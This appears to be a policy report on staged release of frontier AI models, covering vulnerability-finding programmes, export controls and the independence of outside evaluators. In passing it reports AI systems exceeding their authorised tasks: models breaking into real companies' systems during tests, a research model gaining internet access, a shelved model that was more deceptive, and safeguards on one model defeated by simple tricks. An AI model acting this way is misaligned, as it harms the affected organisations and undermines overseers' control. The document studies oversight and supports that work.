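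*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 very highly on cyber skills. Open models have also helped defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Hugging Face used the older GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on American models had blocked its requests.

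Some people doubt that the head start mattered much. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This is decent evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence about what happens when such a model is released without safeguards, as GLM-5.3 was.

### What defenders did with the time

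On 9 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck published *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, a harsh review of Glasswing by its researcher Patrick Garrity. According to the review, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings in open-source software, but Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 of them (about 0.6%) as fixed.

The percentage is unfair to maintainers in one respect, because it includes flaws they hadn't been told about. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown of the ledger, in which a further 4,866 flaws had been reported to the software's maintainers but not yet fixed. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

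Anthropic also runs a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which for the same date shows 629 patches out of 5,087 reports, or 12%. It includes every patch the company knows of, even if the maintainer published no security advisory. The ledger seems to lag well behind the dashboard. Garrity noticed the same mismatch in September in his article on the ledger, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

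| Glasswing's open-source findings | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, by the ledger | 2,298 | 5,083 |
| Fixed, by the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Fixed, by the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

Garrity's most damaging figure is that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes in two months. But the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, so poor record-keeping probably explains most of the apparent standstill. Even so, 12% is low after seven months. In May, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. The two percentages cover different mixes of flaws, but they suggest that new reports have been arriving at least as fast as maintainers can deal with old ones.

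The delay begins before maintainers receive a report, as Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce findings and check their severity. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% as real. In September Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic has also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for every finding. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the very widely used data transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by early November. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six low in severity.

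Large companies appear to have done better than open-source projects at fixing flaws. The German site KIberblick, which checked VulnCheck's review against Anthropic's data in *Glasswing* (2026), points out that the public figures cover only open-source software, so they leave out flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches in its own products. Mozilla made 271 fixes in a single browser version, more than the ledger's total for all open-source software. Companies have paid staff who can fix their code, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down.

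According to Anthropic's May update, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. That is over three times the number of open-source patches on the dashboard after seven months. The Opus flaws may have been easier ones, but the figure helps the case for wider release because it shows how much defensive work people can do with a good model, even if it isn't the most capable, when they have access to it and control the code.

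Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities he could trace to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers, but the number could also be low because defenders repaired the important ones in time.

The backlog has become a risk in itself. Between September and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Garrity had predicted this would happen as findings sat unreported and other people came across them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before the company publishes a serious flaw, starting in January 2027. Anthropic explained that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Yet almost 33,000 of its own candidates had not reached a maintainer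 by November, about two months after GLM-5.3's weights became public.

Glasswing gave its partners a head start and open-source projects a partial one. Anthropic widened access to the model faster than anyone expanded the capacity to check and repair the flaws it found. If a preview is meant to leave time for repairs, the criteria for ending it should include a target number of finished repairs, but Anthropic set no such target.

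### Eighteen days of export controls

By 12 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model, and Mythos 5, a new restricted model. That day the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter requiring a licence for any export of the Mythos and Fable models, so Anthropic could no longer decide alone who got access. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

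Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A company that serves the public over the internet cannot easily check each user's nationality, so a ban on foreigners is in practice a ban on the product. The order also applied inside the company, which few release rules do. It conflicted with Glasswing because Anthropic had announced partners in more than 15 countries ten days earlier.

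The letter had a named decision-maker and took effect immediately, but the criteria behind it were not public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not disclosed the order, which by Anthropic's account cited national security. Outsiders therefore could not tell what was wrong with the models or what would fix it. Officials may not have known either, since they were still debating how to release the models eleven days later. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described infighting in Washington and confusion across the industry about how to measure AI risk.

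Access returned in stages. On Friday 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, as Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reported, citing Reuters. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation by his department's Bureau of Industry and Security of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risks of their reaching people who should not have them. The word "now" suggests that something had changed, and the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards.

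This is the one case in which an evaluation from outside the developer visibly led to controls being lifted. The evaluation was not fully independent, because the same department imposed the controls, judged the evidence and decided to lift the controls. Anthropic was also negotiating with the government about future cooperation, so the evaluation may have been only part of the reason for that decision.

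Critics thought staged release was coming too late. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as an admission that nobody could keep such capabilities from malicious users any longer. GLM-5.2 had appeared the weekend before, and GLM-5.3 soon strengthened his argument. Restricting one company's models does delay malicious users' access to these capabilities, but the length of the delay depends on what its competitors release.

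### GPT-5.6, a preview at the government's request

According to the German broadcaster DW, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic, by contrast, had received an order. OpenAI's preview began on 26 June, the day trusted American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, and by 8 July OpenAI had clearance for a broad launch.

The request delayed GPT-5.6 by twelve days, while the order withdrew a model for eighteen. The request worked about as well and did far less damage, mainly because it came before the launch. No business had yet built anything on GPT-5.6, so nobody lost a tool they relied on.

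A twelve-day preview is also too short to reveal much beyond common faults. The government effectively controlled when the preview began and ended, and OpenAI accepted this.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack, so it delayed the release for more safety testing. When it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it confirmed the rating, making Astra the first model it had placed at that level, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

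The first users of GPT‑6 Astra were organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the aim was to let businesses address their vulnerabilities first, much as Anthropic had intended with Mythos. But the timetable was very different, as OpenAI planned to extend the model to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026).

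A few days is not long enough to repair much software. Anthropic had found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, a figure that presumably excluded the many flaws nobody had patched yet. At best, Astra's early users could have listed the weaknesses in their software and started fixing the worst ones.

The more important restriction was on what the public version would do. OpenAI kept Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, so two stages of release ran at the same time on the same underlying model. This is a sensible way to let most people benefit from a model whose dangers lie in one field, but it makes safety depend on the safeguards separating the two groups. Anyone who paid for ChatGPT could try to get past Astra's safeguards, whereas an attacker who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to get hold of the model.

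The capabilities those safeguards restricted may also have become harder to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models write exploits. Mythos Preview had been the strongest model on that test in May.

OpenAI decided on the delay, the Critical rating and the launch. Less than four weeks passed between the first determination and release. Evaluation changed the outcome, since the August finding delayed a major product, but OpenAI conducted the evaluation and set the threshold.

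### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI twice stopped work on models that the public could not yet use. The first time, it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks after the August finding about Astra.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Unlike the first pause, this one responded to a containment failure that had already happened, and it was broader.

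Both pauses came during training, before outside users or government reviewers would normally have had any input. They show that a leading developer can stop its most valuable work for a week or two and then resume it, which competing companies sometimes treat as impossible. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what to exempt and when to restart, and in August it exempted some work on the model that had caused concern.

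The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a release gate working. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

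After the GPT-4o failure of April 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It kept that promise with GPT-6.1, at real commercial cost. Testers found the problem while customers could still use the previous model, so people outside the company only missed an upgrade.

OpenAI also made this decision without an outside evaluator. Jain's team applied the company's own standard, and the company decided that a successor met it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*, so failing the test delayed OpenAI's next model by about a month.

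## Who evaluates, and what makes them independent

Between 2019 and 2026, outside evaluators tested many new models, but the developers or the US government decided what to do about the results. An evaluator can improve these decisions only if it knows enough to find faults and is free to report them, and meeting both conditions is hard. Most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that build them, or used to, and the most useful evidence is on those companies' computers. Evaluators therefore usually have to negotiate with a developer before they can learn anything worth reporting.

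### The candidates

Government institutes, non-profit research groups, commercial auditors or federally funded research centres could do the evaluations. Universities, non-profits and companies run the federally funded centres for the US government under long contracts.

| Evaluator | Access | Expertise | Funding | Capacity | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes (UK AI Security Institute, US CAISI) | Models before release, under voluntary agreements | Cyberattack and weapons, with help from intelligence and defence agencies | Taxpayers | Substantial, but spread over many developers | Its own reports, within its agreements and the limits of secrecy |
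| Non-profits (METR, Apollo Research) | From a few days with a model to months inside a company | Autonomous agents, deception, monitoring | Mostly donors, with free computing from developers | A handful of people for each company | Its own reports, minus the developer's redactions |
| Commercial auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Security testing and audit procedure | Fees, usually from the developer | Small now, but could grow fastest | Whatever the contract allows |
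| Federally funded research centres | Secret government data, and models by agreement | Nuclear, biological and military systems | The agency that sponsors the centre | Large, but busy with other work | Whatever the agency clears |

Governments know things about weapons that private evaluators may not, and their institutes don't need developers' money. The UK AI Security Institute has also published results that embarrassed both a developer and itself. In August 2026 it reported on a hacking exercise it had given Claude Mythos 5 without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice but no longer is.

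A government institute may still depend on its own government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department, which in June 2026 imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and then lifted them. Such an evaluator could face political pressure to find a model dangerous or safe, regardless of what the developer wants.

Among the non-profits, METR studies how much AI agents can do alone and how well their developers control them. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Apollo also offers a monitoring tool, Watcher, and could face a conflict of interest if a developer it evaluates became a big customer.

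Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want a private market of for-profit and non-profit auditors, partly because they doubt governments alone would be skilled and fast enough. Commercial firms can hire quickly and are used to following written standards, but they also have the strongest reason to please whoever pays them.

Federally funded research centres include most of the US national laboratories and several institutes run by RAND and MITRE. American procurement rules give them unusual access to government and company data. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with private firms for most federal contracts. These rules would suit an AI evaluator well. But the sponsoring agency decides what the centres work on, can keep the results secret, and may itself be a customer for the model being evaluated.

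Outsiders can also make testing more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests that an outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 they stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by accident. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

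Every candidate evaluator is short of people and time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs as its outside testers, and mostly the same organizations appear in other developers' reports. The British institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research's current assessment at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years. If five developers each needed three assessments of that size a year, 30 people would have to work full-time on testing for scheming. This seems achievable, but other teams would have to cover cyberattack, biology and security. Developers also compete for the same people and can usually pay them more.

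### What independence consists of

An evaluator can depend on a developer for its selection, its funding, the scope of its work, permission to publish or future jobs. Independence in most of these respects does not make up for dependence in another. For example, a university team with its own money can contribute little if the developer decides which model it tests.

If the developer selects the evaluator, it can choose a lenient one, or try several and keep the one it likes. Brundage and colleagues propose discouraging this with standard terms for every audit. But some laws leave the choice with the developer. GovAI cites an Illinois bill, SB 315, under which large frontier developers must "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. The word "retain" suggests that the company will choose the auditor and pay it.

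Payment can influence an auditor even when the fee doesn't depend on its findings, because the auditor hopes to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent study of other ways to pay. A common fund could collect money from all developers and pay evaluators, or a government or philanthropist could pay them.

An honest evaluator may still mislead the public if the scope of its evaluation is too narrow. If a company lets outsiders examine only one well-guarded system, readers will learn little about the rest from a favourable report. Evaluators disagree about how to set the scope. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to confirm or disprove. This gives evaluators a clear target and makes evasive answers obvious, but the developer will tend to make claims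 about dangers it has already thought of. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and change the scope as problems emerge. A sensible assessment would start with the developer's claims and reserve perhaps a third of its time for whatever the evaluators find suspicious.

A developer can control publication by vetoing, redacting or delaying a report. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, as Constantin reported, include time to fix problems before the findings appear. Computer security researchers accept similar delays, because publishing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers. But findings withheld until after a release can't inform the decision to release, so the people making that decision should get the full report at once, even if the public has to wait.

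Future employment is the hardest kind of dependence to remove. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may avoid annoying it, and one who has just left may judge former colleagues kindly. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Strict periods would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. For example, Brundage himself and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, both came from OpenAI. A company can also buy an evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, an interpretability company, for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI later chose Goodfire as one of its outside assessors.

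### An experiment with pollution auditors

Some of these arrangements measurably affect what auditors report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The state required many factories to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm. The factories chose and paid their own auditors.

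The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new auditing system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid all auditors the same fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent technical institutes then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more the more closely their readings matched the engineers'.

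Engineers also took measurements at factories under the old system, so the researchers could check auditors' reports in both groups. Under the old system, an implausible number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot from the chimney), when the true figure was about 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

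The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

AI developers often choose and pay their evaluators, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors, so the experiment is a strong warning against laws that make this the standard arrangement. But the experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Paying auditors centrally might have achieved much less if nobody had repeated their measurements.

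There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect in AI. Gujarat's auditors reported a quantity that a second engineer could measure again with the same equipment, whereas two honest teams can get different results from the same AI model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. Paying evaluators for agreement would encourage them all to use the same familiar tests. Gujarat's main problem was false reporting, and nothing suggests that METR or Apollo Research has invented a result. AI evaluators are more likely to miss a danger or to word a doubtful finding gently, and central payment would help only with the gentle wording.

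Random assignment needs many similar auditors, which Gujarat had but AI lacks. A central body could still pick at random from two or three qualified teams, or randomly choose a second team to repeat part of the first team's work. The second team might, for example, rerun a tenth of the tests on the same checkpoint and reread a sample of transcripts. Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy, since it requires only a levy and someone to administer it.

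The fall in pollution would be the hardest result to reproduce with AI. Factories cleaned up because a regulator that could close them received truthful reports. Truthful reports about AI models usually go to the developer and the public, who don't have to act on them.

### Levels of access and assurance

How much a truthful evaluator can find depends on what the developer lets it see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it and time to work on it, and uses these to define three levels of external access.

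| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | Sending requests and reading answers, sometimes with the chain of thought or without refusals | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey box | Some internals as well, such as the probability the model gave each word | Substantial | Models with large gains in capability |
| AL3, white box | All internals, and the ability to fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

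The information given to evaluators might include what data the model learned from, how its safeguards work and what the company's own tests found. Knowing those results lets evaluators look for what the company missed. Access time ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. With only a few days, an evaluator mostly has to run tests it already has, and can't write new ones or fix one that breaks.

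With better access, evaluators miss fewer dangerous abilities. They also raise fewer false alarms, which should appeal to developers. But evaluators could leak trade secrets or unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with methods other industries use, including temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms.

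They suggest AL3, the deepest level of access, when a release decision depends on the evaluation. Every decision in a strict staged release does, so by that criterion each gate for a frontier model would require AL3, which few evaluators have ever had.

Assurance is how much confidence evaluators' conclusions deserve, as distinct from access, which is what they can see. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they verify more for themselves and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions. At the fourth level, they can rule out any significant deception by the company.

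The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, so no audit of a frontier developer can currently rule out that the company is seriously misleading its auditors. People who rely on an evaluation at a gate should know this, and a careful report would state which of the company's statements the evaluators accepted without checking.

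Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, because AI systems can change within days. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could repeat other people's measurements, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluation groups or insurers that would gain from more auditing, but that interest gives them little reason to favour oversight of the auditors.

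### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its models. Testing a finished model through an interface cannot show whether the company's monitors work or whether staff respond to alarms. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company, usually at its offices, with access to its systems, documents and staff. Banks and meat plants already host inspectors this way. Working on site can also be more secure, because sensitive material never has to leave the building.

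METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The fact that one person found so many in three weeks suggests that a larger team would find others.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

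GovAI sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle in advance: what the evaluators may examine, how they gather information, when they come, how long they stay, what terms protect each party, what they publish, and where they report serious concerns. At a minimum, GovAI wants evaluators to examine the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of models throughout development. A developer that refuses a request for access should explain why.

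Evaluators can visit at the developer's discretion, at regular intervals, after an incident or unannounced. GovAI recommends a continuous presence, which would make it hard for a company to make things look better just before an inspection. GovAI would let the developer redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and wants the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt. Unresolved concerns would go to the board, and to a government body as a last resort. Evaluators who stay for years may grow friendly with the people they assess, so rotating the evaluators would be wise.

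On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). *Minimum Conditions* asks developers to use evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs and that have no other significant business with one. It calls for several organisations with different expertise in each company, and for evaluators to be free to report disagreements with one another or with staff and to give the board their unfiltered views. Developers should have only a limited time to redact a report, and should do so only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy. The signatories also want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, and to be protected against retaliation, including through funding that continues after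 an unflattering report.

The letter forbids payment that depends on the findings but permits ordinary fees from the developer. Gujarat's old system would arguably have met that condition, since factories did not formally pay for a particular result. The demand for secure funding matters more because it addresses evaluators' fear of losing future work.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The first phase, which OpenAI announced on 16 November, gives them less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms most fully. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with raw chains of thought,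 many transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go to OpenAI's contact person, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. OpenAI's protocols for the programme also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

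Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that only OpenAI uses. This is the worst term for a staged release, because internal models get the least outside scrutiny and an early gate would have to work while a model is still internal. However, the board committee will receive the complete report, and Transluce can tell the public what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

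The other assessors have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and he is right that it differs from independent evaluation, though it may still be useful.

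Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to undermine their own controls or the alignment of their successors. The investigation is meant to cover training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo Research can say that OpenAI wouldn't. Evaluators must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance.

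This rule may discourage the staff who have the most to tell. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

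By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about the scope of Apollo's assignment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. It is too early to know who is right. But if the two parties can read an agreement so differently within three weeks, it left too much for the developer to interpret.

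Anthropic seems to have gone further. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that since October six METR staff have had nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

### Whether companies act on the findings

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that developers respond to outside evaluators. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published since March 2023, and judged 211 of these to be adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. For 154 (86%) of the 179 that met their standard for significant risk, the company had not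 publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. They found some effect on public policy for 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific step, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a problem would count as having done nothing, so the share of findings that led to changes may be far higher than 14%. Companies may keep quiet because describing a repair can help attackers and admitting a fault can invite lawsuits. Casper has also argued elsewhere for greater outside access. Still, the study measures what outsiders can verify, and by that measure outside evaluation has had little visible effect. It would help to require developers to reply in writing to each serious finding before the next gate, and to have the evaluator check the repair.

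METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show what power a developer can have over a report it dislikes or finds too revealing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic deserves credit for allowing this criticism to appear, but a right of veto can also make reviewers cautious from the start.

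On 5 November METR published the results of a much deeper assessment, for which Anthropic had supplied extensive private data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

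This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence it used, but they can't check the reasoning. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes an independent reading of it more valuable.

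Anthropic has a good reason to redact, since details of how to speed up AI research could make the risk worse if a competitor got them. But an outsider cannot distinguish such a redaction from one that protects the company's reputation. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving complete reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. A second evaluator with the same clearance could also read the full version and publish only whether it agreed.

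Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that METR had some influence, but Anthropic said it had relied on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A future version of the Belfer study might not count this as a response.

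Preparing for an outside evaluation can also reveal problems before the evaluators start work. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

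## Who can hold or reverse a release

An evaluator that finds a serious fault may have no power to stop a release. When METR judged part of Anthropic's risk report far from adequate, for instance, Anthropic alone decided what to do about its models. Evaluation at each stage can prevent a release only if somebody has the authority to hold the model back, and existing laws mostly leave that authority with the developer.

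### Setting the standard, testing and deciding

At each stage, someone sets the standard, someone tests the model against it, and someone decides whether the release goes ahead. Setting the standard is partly political because it determines how much risk the public has to accept in return for a useful product. Testing is technical. The decision-maker has to be able to impose an expensive delay and take the blame if the decision turns out badly.

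It is safer to have different people write the standard, run the tests, and decide on releases. A body that both writes the standard and runs the tests can reinterpret the standard when a result is awkward, and nobody else may be able to tell. Testers who also decide may become too cautious, since people will blame them for a harmful release but rarely for delaying a useful model. A developer that does all three has the opposite bias, because it loses money while it waits. But a separate decision-maker who doesn't understand the tests may accept a weak result or panic over a harmless one.

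A gate also needs rules for what happens if a system fails a test or the decision-maker doesn't answer in time, and a way to appeal. The table compares the main arrangements in late 2026.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who decides | After a failure or silence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI | OpenAI, sometimes with outsiders | OpenAI's leaders, under its board | The leaders choose | None for outsiders |
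| White House accord | Each company, with shared standards to follow | An internal team and an outside auditor | The company | The company repairs the problem | None |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | The developer | Fines for breaking its own published rules | Courts |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The law in outline, the developer in detail | The developer and often outsiders | The developer, but the European Commission can step in | Release needs no approval, but fines or withdrawal may follow | EU courts |
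| Executive Order 14409 | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Government agencies | Formally the developer | No public rule | None in the order |

### Company commitments

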